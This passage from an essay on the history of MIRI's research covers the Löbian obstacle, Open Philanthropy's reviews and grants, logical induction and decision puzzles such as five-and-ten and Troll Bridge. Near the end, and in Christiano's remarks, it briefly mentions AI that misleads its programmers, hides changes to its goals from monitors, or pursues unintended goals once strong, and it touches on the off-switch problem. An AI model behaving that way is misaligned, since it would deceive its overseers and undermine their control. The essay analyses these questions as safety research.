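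The more sceptical adviser added that even a theorem-proving AI would have easier ways around the problem. Its designers could add enough reflection axioms for any finite number of generations, or they could build it in modules and let it improve some of them freely as long as those modules kept certain fairly weak properties.

The less sceptical adviser deferred to Christiano's essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, available on the website Arbital. Christiano imagined an AI that shares our values and estimates quantities as well as people do. When it considers building a successor, it has to estimate how good the world will be if that successor exists. It can estimate this as it would any other quantity, without predictably getting it too high or too low, so it will give the successor the right weight in its plans. It doesn't need a proof that the successor's beliefs are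 true. Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could safely leave it to such an AI. His main argument is the one MIRI's agenda had put in a footnote.

Christiano then challenged the claim that tiny risks add up over billions of changes. He thought the relevant number of changes was in the tens, because developers can save up small improvements and install them together. Ten packages that each raise efficiency by 30% multiply it by more than 13, and by then the AI can do so much more design work that the original effort hardly matters. While developers assemble each package, the old version still runs at 77% (1/1.3) of the new one's speed. With ten changes, a risk of one in a thousand at each would keep the total near 1%, whereas Yudkowsky's billion steps required a risk of about one in a hundred billion at each.

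Christiano also thought the worrying errors were rare, because they would have to leave the program working almost exactly as intended while changing what it was trying to do, and then stay hidden. Earlier versions of the program could monitor later ones for signs of this.

Christiano's count stops once the AI has made its makers' work obsolete, though later generations will go on changing themselves. For the total risk to stay low, each generation has to be better than the last at avoiding mistakes. That is plausible if the early generations share our values and are well calibrated, but he assumed both. His reply works well against the demand for near-perfect proofs, but much less well against doubts about those assumptions.

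Christiano thought an agent should treat its own judgments much as it treats those of wise friends, as strong evidence that new considerations can overturn. Let X be the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". If Christiano learns that he gives X a probability of 49%, he sees that X is true and changes his mind. A theorem, by contrast, stays a theorem whatever else one learns. He agreed that nobody could explain how an agent learns which sources to trust, including itself. But he expected researchers to need quite different techniques to find out, and he saw little use in methods for approving successors unless those methods also improved an agent's predictions.

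### Symptoms and ailments

Soares agreed with much of this. He wrote that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that a principled probabilistic reasoner would probably not face analogous problems, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He wanted to turn that intuition into mathematics. He in effect acknowledged that MIRI was searching where the light was, because logic was the main tool available for describing what programs do, and until a better one came along "we're forced to use the tools we have on hand".

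But he rejected the argument that AI systems would be safe from the problem because they use rules of thumb. He argued that a rule of thumb that approximates a method that doesn't work probably won't work well either, and that diagonalization isn't specific to logic. Diagonalization means using a system's own answer to make that answer wrong, as Fallenstein had done in 2013 with the routine that always defied its judge. If a program announced what you would do next and you always did the opposite, it would always be wrong, whether it used proofs, probabilities or a neural network.

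The example correctly shows that any predictor whose predictions people can act on will get some questions wrong, but it doesn't establish the Löbian obstacle, because it doesn't show that such a predictor is unable to trust a successor in general. That difficulty came from accepting only proof, and Soares had just agreed that probabilistic reasoners would probably escape it. His two statements are consistent only if what carries over to real AI is the general need to handle self-reference, of which the difficulty of approving successors is one special case.

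Soares said as much in his answer about the easier escapes. He said MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help, but he gave no details. The 2013 argument over fixed checkers suggests one reason, since the problem returns as soon as the AI tries to replace its checking module. He granted that a finite stack of axioms helps "in a sense", but MIRI wasn't planning to run arithmetical agents, for which it could simply have picked a large number of levels. Its researchers mostly chose problems by imagining how to design a safe AI with vast computing power, rather than by working backwards from imagined disasters. They noticed that their best models of reasoning broke down over self-reference, and hoped that studying this failure would help them find the underlying problem.

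Soares saw these failures as symptoms of a deeper problem, the lack of a better model. That explains why Beckstead never got his example of a disaster. It also means that fixing a failure without addressing the deeper problem is worth little. But a failure is evidence of that problem only if the problem causes it, and a reasoner that accepts only proofs may fail to trust itself merely because it accepts only proofs. The paradoxes of the 2013 probabilistic reasoner are some evidence of a deeper cause. Soares expected a better probabilistic reasoner to avoid them, which suggests that the cause lay in the models, as he would have agreed.

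He thought that choosing which open problem to pursue was a matter of mathematical intuition, which is hard to convey, and that outsiders could judge MIRI's intuitions more easily as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to. He thought they still disagreed because he was more pessimistic than the advisers about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Reviewing a paper about Löb's theorem could not have settled either question, because neither depends on the theorem.

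### What the reviews could measure

Soares attached to his comments an excerpt from an email that Yudkowsky had written about MIRI's method before the reviews. Yudkowsky thought that progress in AI safety consisted mostly of gaining conceptual clarity. His example was the off switch. People first joked that holding it might be dangerous. The researcher Stuart Armstrong then proposed utility indifference, which adjusts an AI's goals so that it doesn't care whether anyone presses the switch. The scheme failed, but anyone who had seen it knew that there was a problem to solve and what one attempt looked like.

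Yudkowsky expected any technique that ended up in a safe AI to have a simple core that takes three paragraphs to explain and looks obvious afterwards. He wrote that where MIRI's results looked difficult, its researchers were flailing around in a subject they found confusing. By this standard, the HOL paper, which reviewers admired most for its difficulty, was among the least likely to be useful, and "a student could have done this" was not a criticism. This view has some merit, but it gives outsiders no way to tell whether an easy result is a simple core or just easy. Yudkowsky's example also came from the shutdown problem, whose relevance even Steinhardt had accepted.

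Soares had sent Beckstead forecasts of how external reviewers would judge each paper. They can be set beside the published reviews:

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the external reviewers thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HOL paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | One review, very favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviews, both unexcited |
| Paper on delayed answers | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviews, both largely negative |

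He was too pessimistic about the HOL paper and roughly right about the others. He correctly predicted complaints that the paper on delays ignored standard simplifications, which he said would have broken its connection to the real problem. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called a result in that paper incorrect, but one reviewer found several gaps in the proof of its main theorem. The reviewer suspected the authors could fix them with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

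His forecasts for the advisers' view of AI risk were lower still. He gave the HOL paper a 55% chance of "bad" and a 15% chance of "good". Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had expected the reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, their lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence about MIRI's progress, and it doesn't count in MIRI's favour.

Judging by the two organisations' accounts, the papers may not have been a fair sample of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy described them as among MIRI's best in MIRI's own judgment, but it had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped to write. This excluded the results on programs that cooperate by proof and on reasoners that know their own probabilities, which were probably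 better known than anything on the list.

Soares had counted *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on delays as a single result, but Open Philanthropy counted them as two, which apparently pushed his fifth choice off the list. That was a paper by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein on how agents that learn about one another can each treat what the others are really like as a possibility. Soares gave it a chance of over 40% of impressing external reviewers, higher than he gave any of the papers they saw.

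A better sample might well have improved the verdict on MIRI's productivity, but it would probably have improved the verdict on relevance less, because that rested on the agenda itself. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it related to making AI safer, and he talked with MIRI's staff many times. The largest gap in the sample was logical induction, which MIRI thought more impressive than its older work. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation on it and reviewed it, but no outsider reviewed it, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

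## 2016 to 2019: what remained of the puzzles without proof-based agents

In September 2016, MIRI published *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues), which described a reasoner that did not rely on proofs and that a computer could in principle run. Readers could now apply the first of the three tests to self-trust by asking whether the difficulty persists when the formalism changes. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the reasoner to handle logical uncertainty, and self-trust turned out to be one of its properties.

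### Beliefs as prices

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for doubt about the digits of π. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Since a true conclusion follows from anything, 1 + 1 = 2 implies every mathematical truth, so a reasoner who obeys this rule must be as sure of every mathematical truth as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this standard with a weaker one. They imagined a reasoner who sets a price each day for shares in every mathematical statement and has to buy and sell at those prices. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Meanwhile a slow process, such as mathematicians publishing checked proofs, releases theorems one after another. A good reasoner should price statements accurately before the proofs appear.

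The test of the prices is whether a trader can make money from them. A trader is a rule that determines what to buy and sell each day from the prices so far. It is efficient if the time needed to compute each day's trades is at most proportional to some fixed power of the number of days so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, counting every combination of true and false statements that the published theorems still allow.

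Suppose the reasoner always charges 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. By day 1,000 it has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000, and it gains another 50 cents every day. A trader can even profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose neither φ nor ψ is provable but "φ or ψ" is. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5 on a portfolio worth at least $10.

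The definition takes one sentence:

> A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

The main theorem is that logical inductors exist for any such process of releasing theorems. The proof gives an algorithm that lists all efficient traders, assigns each a series of budgets so that it can't go too far into debt, and combines their orders into those of one giant trader, with less weight on traders further down the list. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the giant trader could too. On day n the algorithm looks for prices at which the giant trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever the truth turns out to be. Its total gains therefore stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

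Such prices exist only because the traders are restricted to orders that change continuously with the prices. If a trader buys a statement at one price and sells it at another, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

This criterion has many consequences. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" settles at about 10 cents for large n. If a program can list infinitely many theorems efficiently, by the standard applied to traders, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

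### Sentences about their own price

The reasoner in MIRI's 2013 draft had trouble with a sentence equivalent to "my probability is less than 1". Similar sentences exist for a logical inductor, because it computes its prices and arithmetic can describe computations. For each day n, let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is 70 cents, χ is true and traders should buy it, but if the price is 90 cents, χ is false and they should sell.

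There would be no stable price if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, but with continuous traders there is one, and it approaches 80 cents as the days go on. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on, and the sentence looks 80% likely to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you are to be less than 80% confident of this very claim at ten o'clock tomorrow. As ten o'clock approaches, your confidence keeps moving back towards 80%.

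A logical inductor's knowledge of its own prices has a small margin of error. If the price of a statement lies between two bounds with a little room to spare, the inductor becomes nearly certain of this, and both the room it needs and its remaining doubt shrink towards zero. The 2013 reasoner had to be completely certain of such facts immediately. That requirement made it impossible for the reasoner to be certain that it met its own standard of accuracy.

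Gödel's second theorem still limits logical inductors. A logical inductor that learns from the theorems of Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain that no proof of a given length will contain a contradiction, even for lengths that grow as fast as any program can compute. But its probability for the general sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues remarked that trusting a proof system in this way is quite different from trusting oneself, so they also asked what a logical inductor believes about its own later beliefs.

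### The self-trust theorem

Roughly, the theorem is that if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above p, it now gives the statement a probability of at least about p. In symbols:

> E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

Here φ is the statement, P_later(φ) is its price on some later day, and E_now is today's expectation, given what follows the bar. The exact version concerns a whole sequence of statements φₙ, one for each day n, and a later day f(n):

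> Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[ Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ]

The term 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if the later price is at or below pₙ and rises continuously to 1 as the price goes slightly above pₙ. The sign ≳ means that the left side may be less than the right, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows.

An invented example shows why the prices have to behave like this. Suppose a reasoner thinks there is a 20% chance that in a year it will price some conjecture above 95 cents. By the theorem, it should give a probability of at least about 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%, to the price going above 95 cents and the conjecture being true. Suppose it gives this only 10%. A trader can then buy one share in "both" for 10 cents and sell 0.95 of a share in "the price will be above 95 cents" for 19 cents, for a profit of 9 cents. If the price doesn't go above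 95 cents, both contracts are worthless and the trader keeps the 9 cents. If it does, the trader owes 95 cents but holds what is now in effect a share in the conjecture, which the market will buy for more than 95 cents. The trader gains either way, and can repeat the trade with other conjectures until the reasoner corrects its prices.

The blurring matters because full trust would sometimes be a mistake. Let φ be the sentence "my later price will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so the reasoner should not defer to that price. A logical inductor can make this exception. It gives φ a very low probability if it supposes that φ's later price will be exactly 50 cents, but roughly 50% if it supposes only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents.

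In the tiling draft's case of a builder and its successor, the troublesome step was "if the successor proves that action b is safe, then b is safe". The theorem provides a substitute, "if I come to think b is at least 95% likely to be safe, then b is at least about 95% likely to be safe". The reasoner can believe this without proving its own soundness.

Löb's argument fails here because one of the three facts it needs is that if "P implies Q" and P are both provable, then Q is provable. This no longer holds when "provable" is replaced with "more than 95% probable". If "P implies Q" and P each have a probability of 96%, Q is only guaranteed a probability of at least 92%. Requiring certainty would restore the fact, but the only statements whose prices approach $1 in the long run are those that the axioms prove, so an agent that required certainty would be acting on proofs again.

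### Whether the obstacle was an artifact

Garrabrant and colleagues gave no verdict on the Löbian obstacle in their paper's closing discussion. They called the kind of self-trust that logical inductors achieve "a subtle subject" and left it for another paper. But some of their remarks suggest that they saw the obstacle as a limitation of formal proof systems. They wrote that strong forms of self-trust are impossible for such systems, while human mathematicians trust their future reasoning fairly well most of the time, and that formal logic is inadequate for modelling self-reference. They credited their success with paradoxes to the continuity of the traders, and suspected that other reasoners with limited time for deduction could use the same method.

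Continuity means that traders can't react to arbitrarily small differences in price. This supports Christiano's idea, which Yudkowsky had found intriguing in 2013, that the impossibility of defining truth comes from demanding infinite precision. It also supports Soares's 2016 concession that a principled probabilistic reasoner would probably not have the proof-based agent's problem. Soares had wanted mathematics to replace that intuition, and the self-trust theorem provides some.

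The claim that an agent can't trust its own later conclusions was an artifact of requiring proof, but agents without proof still had to deal with self-reference. A market whose traders can react abruptly has no stable price for the paradoxical sentences, so logical induction had to rule out such traders. Its designers probably wouldn't have known to do this without the earlier paradoxes, which MIRI's researchers had been studying for years. This supports working on problems that may be artifacts, although the restriction has so far helped only with another theoretical reasoner.

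The first test also requires the new formalism to do the job of the old one, and logical induction does only part of it. The tiling draft was about approving a successor that acts. A logical inductor doesn't act or even choose which questions to consider. The theorem about it covers only its own later prices, not a successor built on other principles or the consequences of what that successor does. Logical induction would need an added method for making decisions, which might bring difficulties of its own.

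The trust is also weaker than Yudkowsky wanted. Someone who trusts their later judgments at 95% expects up to one in twenty of them to be wrong. Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small independent risks add up over a billion self-modifications. By that argument, logical induction avoids the obstacle only by providing weaker trust than the task requires. That trust may still be enough if Christiano was right that only tens of changes matter.

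The theorem's guarantees also hold only in the long run, and nobody can compute how long that is. Suppose a program could compute, for any provable statement, a day after which its price stays above 99 cents, a day after which it stays above 99.9 cents, and so on. We could then find out whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while also watching for a price that fell below one of these thresholds after the computed day. One of the two searches would always succeed, but Gödel's and Turing's results rule out any such method. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a particular question on a particular day.

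Garrabrant and colleagues admitted that their algorithm had "abysmal runtime" and was not meant for practical use. They compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly, but which weighs many predictors as practical methods in statistics and machine learning do. They hoped designers could use logical induction as a similar reference point, relating the approximations in a real system to a procedure known to behave well. They also proposed an experiment that would take a limited subject and a collection of simple, fast traders, find approximately stable prices with standard methods, and test whether the result learns to respect logical patterns. Critics would have learned more about the work's relevance from such an experiment than from another theorem.

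### The grant of 2017

When Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 in 2016, no outsider had reviewed logical induction. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3,750,000 over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. Beckstead investigated both grants. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for renewing and enlarging the grant sooner than expected.

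One reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The machine learning community generally regarded the researcher as outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with these qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The other reason was that it had since made several more grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

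MIRI reported in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that its funder had become more favourable about its technical output. That is accurate, but Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research's value had changed much less. It wrote that the balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical. It now saw a more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety. It also said it would not usually offer so large a grant based on such a review alone, and mentioned MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive perspective and history in the field.

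A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a very large benefit. But this argument requires the work to be both unusual and possibly valuable, and critics had never denied that it was unusual. One enthusiastic expert is weaker evidence when the funder has looked for such a person before without success. The review answered the complaint that MIRI's results were the sort a student could produce, but did little to answer the charge that they were irrelevant. In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted another $2,652,500 over two years, and its view of the basic arguments for and against had changed little.

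### The five-and-ten problem

Besides self-trust, which concerns what an agent believes, MIRI's researchers had a second puzzle about how an agent compares its possible actions. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) criticised traditional models of rational action for treating the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, and one that knew enough could reason about its own program as it does about anything else. The five-and-ten problem shows how such reasoning can go wrong.

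An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and how the payoffs work. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with, so that U = 5 if A = 5 and U = 10 if A = 10. The agent searches for proofs of statements of this form:

> If A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y.

If the agent finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This rule looks sensible, since the agent takes the $5 only if it has proved that doing so is better.

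Now let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent's search finds a proof of a statement in which x is greater than y, so the agent takes the $5.
2. Then A = 5 and U = 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. Since A is not 10, the second half of P is true as well, because a conditional with a false first half is true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument uses only the agent's program and the payoffs, which arithmetic can describe, so "if □P, then P" is provable.
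5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every statement in the proof is true, including P. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. Proving this kind of "if" statement therefore doesn't show what would happen if the agent took the $10, which is what the agent needs to know.

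Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proved a version for reasoners with limited time and memory. A real agent therefore can't be counted on to avoid the theorem's consequences just because it has to stop searching for proofs at some point.

A more promising response is to blame the agent's rule. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with a choice between drinking a coffee, worth 1, and dying, worth −100. If the agent can prove that it will choose death, it chooses death. Otherwise, it drinks the coffee. Under this rule, a proof that the agent will choose death would lead it to choose death, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and the agent dies. The mistake in the rule is obvious, because a proof that you will do something is not a reason to do it.

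The same mistake is hidden in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can prove that if A = 10 then U = 10. So "if A = 10 then U = 0" can be true only if A is not 10, and P amounts to the claim that the agent takes the $5. In effect, the agent's rule is to take the $5 if it can prove that it will.

A small change to the rule avoids this mistake. The agent starts with the best outcome, $10, looks for an action that provably leads to it, and moves on to worse outcomes only if there is none. It finds a very short proof that taking the $10 leads to $10, so it takes the $10. On this view, the five-and-ten problem looks like a bug in an imaginary program, since this version of it results from a badly chosen rule and doesn't affect all agents that act on proofs.

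MIRI, though, saw the puzzle as an example of a wider problem, how an agent should evaluate hypotheticals about its own actions. A program that will take the $5 can't take the $10, any more than a calculator can display 5 when asked for 2 + 2. Yet to choose well, the program has to consider what would happen if it did. Logical induction does not remove this problem, which Garrabrant and colleagues listed among their open questions, with Fermat's last theorem as an example. Before the theorem was proved in 1994, a mathematician could reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false. After the proof, strict logic allowed anything to follow. The probabilities a logical inductor assigns in such impossible cases may be reasonable before it sees the proof, but Garrabrant and colleagues had no guarantee that they are.

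An agent that reasons with probabilities might compare its average payoff when it takes the $5 with its average payoff when it takes the $10. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the second average is undefined because it covers no cases. The agent can then hold any belief about the $10 and never find out that it is wrong. The standard remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally ignores its own judgment and acts at random. If it does so one time in a hundred, it will take the $10 about once in every 200 choices and learn that the payoff is $10.

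### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents a puzzle that survives these repairs. Demski credited the results to fellow researcher Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll living underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10.

In the purely logical version, the agent compares its actions by what it can prove about them in Peano arithmetic. The troll counts faulty logic as a bad reason, so it blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. To keep the proof short, suppose the agent crosses only if it proves that crossing is worth 10. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

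1. Suppose that Q is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing is worth 10. So it is provable both that crossing is worth 10 and that it is worth −10. Since the agent did cross, and arithmetic can verify what a program did, it is also provable that it crossed.
3. Together these prove that 10 = −10, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
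5. So if Q is provable, then Q is true. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem Q is provable.

If arithmetic is consistent, the agent never crosses, even though the bridge is safe. Staying put is understandable, since the agent's safety depends on its own logic being consistent, which it can't prove. But its reason is odd, because it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it has proved that the bridge would blow up, as though crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent.

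The argument can be rebuilt for an agent that uses probabilities. This agent estimates the average payoff of crossing and of staying, and chooses the higher. One time in a hundred, it explores by acting at random. The troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses for a bad reason, which now means crossing when its own estimates favor staying. The argument assumes only that the agent accepts proofs, meaning that if crossing provably leads to −10, the agent estimates the payoff of crossing at −10. Let Q be the same statement as before.

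1. Suppose that Q is provable. Then the agent's estimate for crossing is −10, which is worse than the 0 for staying.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway. It can only be exploring, and it is crossing against its own estimate.
3. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if Q is provable, then Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent accepts the proof and doesn't cross except when it explores, and then the troll blows up the bridge, which confirms the agent's belief every time. An agent that expected 10 from crossing would have crossed deliberately, and the troll would have let it pass, so that belief would also have been correct. Because of Löb's theorem, however, this agent can only reach the belief that crossing is bad.

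### Whether it takes a troll

The troll lets through any agent that crosses because it judges crossing to be best, and such an agent needs no special knowledge or skill. So the agent in the puzzle loses because of how it forms its estimate. An obvious objection is that nobody will ever meet such a troll, and that an environment that inspects an agent's reasoning and punishes part of it can make any method of reasoning look bad. A troll that blew up the bridge under agents that do arithmetic correctly would teach us nothing about arithmetic, but the puzzle's troll is fairer than that.

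Another reply is to drop the assumption that the agent accepts proofs, at least about what would happen if it acted differently. The coffee example supports this, since what follows from the fact that I crossed may differ from what the bridge would do if I crossed. People seem to distinguish the two without effort. But this reply requires an account of what else should determine the agent's opinion, and in 2019 there was no accepted one. Troll Bridge is a useful test of proposals because it rules out any in which a proof of "if I cross, I get −10" is enough to settle the agent's opinion.

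The assumption is also stronger than it looks, because the proof needs arithmetic to establish that if Q is provable, the agent will already believe Q when it decides. That is reasonable for an agent who is certain of every theorem at once. A logical inductor comes to believe theorems eventually, but there is no computable limit on how long it takes, so the argument doesn't apply to it as it stands. Someone would have to show that a version of the trap still arises when the agent has only gradually come to believe the proof.

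Part of the trap doesn't depend on proofs. Imagine a simple learning program that keeps a running average of what it has received for crossing, crosses whenever the average is above 0, and explores once in a hundred times. If the designer starts the average at 1, the program crosses on purpose, gets 10, and keeps crossing forever. If the designer starts it at −1, the program stays put until it explores, gets blown up, and lowers its average. It then makes the same mistake as the agent that accepts proofs, without using Löb's theorem. A well-known remedy in machine learning is to give untried actions optimistic starting values. This doesn't work for the agent that accepts proofs, because Löb's theorem fixes its estimate before it has any experience.

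The trap can also arise without a troll. A man who drives over a mountain pass only when he is drunk will find that his trips end badly, and may decide that the road is dangerous. He has applied what he learned from taking the road for a bad reason to taking it for a good one. Statisticians would call this a confounded comparison, and could deal with it, for example by looking at what happens to sober drivers. But the man has no data from deliberate trips, and his belief that the road is dangerous keeps him from collecting any.

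The two difficulties in Troll Bridge do differently on the first test. Many kinds of agent can learn the wrong lesson from their own unusual behaviour, but only agents that let proofs settle such questions can be certain, before any trial, that crossing must end in disaster. The puzzle was new mainly because of this certainty, but a designer of real systems has more reason to worry about the wrong lesson. If an AI system's developers stepped in whenever it departed from its own assessment, for example, it would get bad results from every departure, including those that would have turned out well. The developers could discover this by looking at when they had intervened.

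## 2017 to 2022: whether a full theory of reasoning is needed

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of HRAD, a few months before the organization's larger grant to MIRI. Earlier critics had mostly argued about particular puzzles, such as the Löbian obstacle. Dewey asked whether the people who build advanced AI would ever use the theory that work on these puzzles was aiming for, a complete account of how an ideal agent forms beliefs and makes decisions.

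He often came away from conversations with MIRI's staff without a clear reason for their priorities, so he reconstructed the argument himself:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and with many plausible systems people won't be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. If designers have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes.
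3. Even minor mistakes in an advanced AI's design are likely to leave it pursuing something its makers didn't want, with catastrophic results.
4. So designers should aim for a deep understanding of what they are building, and that description is the place to start.

The argument relies on the record of basic science, in which people such as James Clerk Maxwell and Alan Turing felt confused by something and found truths that nobody could have predicted. It does not refer to any particular disaster or HRAD problem.

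Dewey agreed that AI would have a huge impact, that people might lose the chance to intervene, and that theories such as AIXI are unsatisfying in most or all of the ways MIRI described. About mistakes, he agreed only that some plausible kinds would be catastrophic. He thought people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description that made them confident in it, but he mainly doubted whether HRAD would supply such a description.

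### Dewey's estimates

Dewey tentatively put the chance that HRAD's results would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He lowered his estimate to about 20% because few AI researchers were enthusiastic about HRAD. The 20% was his probability that mature HRAD work, with little other safety research alongside it, would significantly help people build AI that does what they want. He expected other research to do much of this work, so he lowered the estimate again to about 10%, the figure he thought should guide decisions. He therefore thought HRAD would probably be irrelevant, and that even if it was relevant, much of the effort might do more good elsewhere.

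His main reason for the 25% was that he knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system without the problem. AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of prediction were the closest things to finished HRAD work, and nobody seemed to have applied them in this way. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

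He also suspected that any practical approximation would lose the properties that made the ideal theory attractive, and that even a correct description might be useless. For example, one could perhaps describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff's method, but the description might not help anyone understand how the network works or when it will fail.

Dewey said that attempts to apply complete theories of reasoning to existing systems would be very informative and were the most likely thing to raise his estimate. Few people on either side of the dispute named a result that would change their minds. The attempts Dewey described were feasible, and the small experiment that Garrabrant and colleagues had proposed for logical induction would have been a step towards one.

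He treated the lack of enthusiasts as evidence because AI researchers had taken up other problems that MIRI had raised, such as how to specify an AI's goals, so he thought MIRI's position outside academia couldn't be the whole explanation. But MIRI's decision theory was a counterexample. It also had few advocates in academic philosophy, though a few philosophers who had studied it closely had convinced him that it was a significant advance. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for its lack of support, but he didn't apply that explanation to HRAD because it had no comparable group of experts behind it. By October Open Philanthropy could cite one such expert, the machine learning researcher who admired logical induction.

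He preferred research on training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano's writing. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It might also learn to check with people in unfamiliar situations. It wouldn't have to imitate human judgment perfectly, because even a vague idea of what people want would include that they don't want to be killed, and the system could ask them about the rest.

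If the lack of a theory did cause trouble, Dewey expected some of it to appear in weaker systems first, when researchers could still respond. He acknowledged that some failures would appear only in very capable systems, that his arguments here were loose, and that few people had worked on the approach. A 10% chance was still enough for him to want HRAD to continue, since nobody else was likely to fund it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size for the purpose.

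### Soares's replies

Soares thought Dewey's reconstruction was a decent summary, but he changed its third premise. In his version, many mistakes that seem small early in a design can make the resulting system extremely hard to align. His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Decades later, this choice is still a major source of security holes.

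He did not expect an advanced AI's code to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working, and that it was also likely to make the system so obviously misaligned that nobody would use it. If a careful team failed, he thought the most probable reasons were that it couldn't build advanced AI at all, or that it could see its AI was misaligned but couldn't work out how to fix it.

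This version is more plausible than the claim that minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic. But the example shows only that early choices can have bad consequences, not that a theory of ideal reasoning would reveal which ones will. Turing's theory of computation, one of Soares's favourite precedents, doesn't distinguish between the two ways of storing text.

Soares also put less weight than Dewey had on unforeseeable problems. He wrote that MIRI often thought about easily predicted kinds of failure, but chose basic problems because work on them should help with many failures at once. For example, any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to handle logical uncertainty, and people who understand how it does so will find it easier to direct the system at the right goal. He thought this sort of understanding would be particularly hard to improvise late in a project.

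Dewey asked for an example of a failure that some HRAD topic would address. A further reply from MIRI's side listed several kinds of failure, including an AI that learns to mislead its programmers and a goal that matches the intended one only while the AI is weak. But it said there was usually no simple link between a particular HRAD problem and a particular failure. Beckstead had asked for much the same thing four years earlier, and the answer was now clearer but no more specific.

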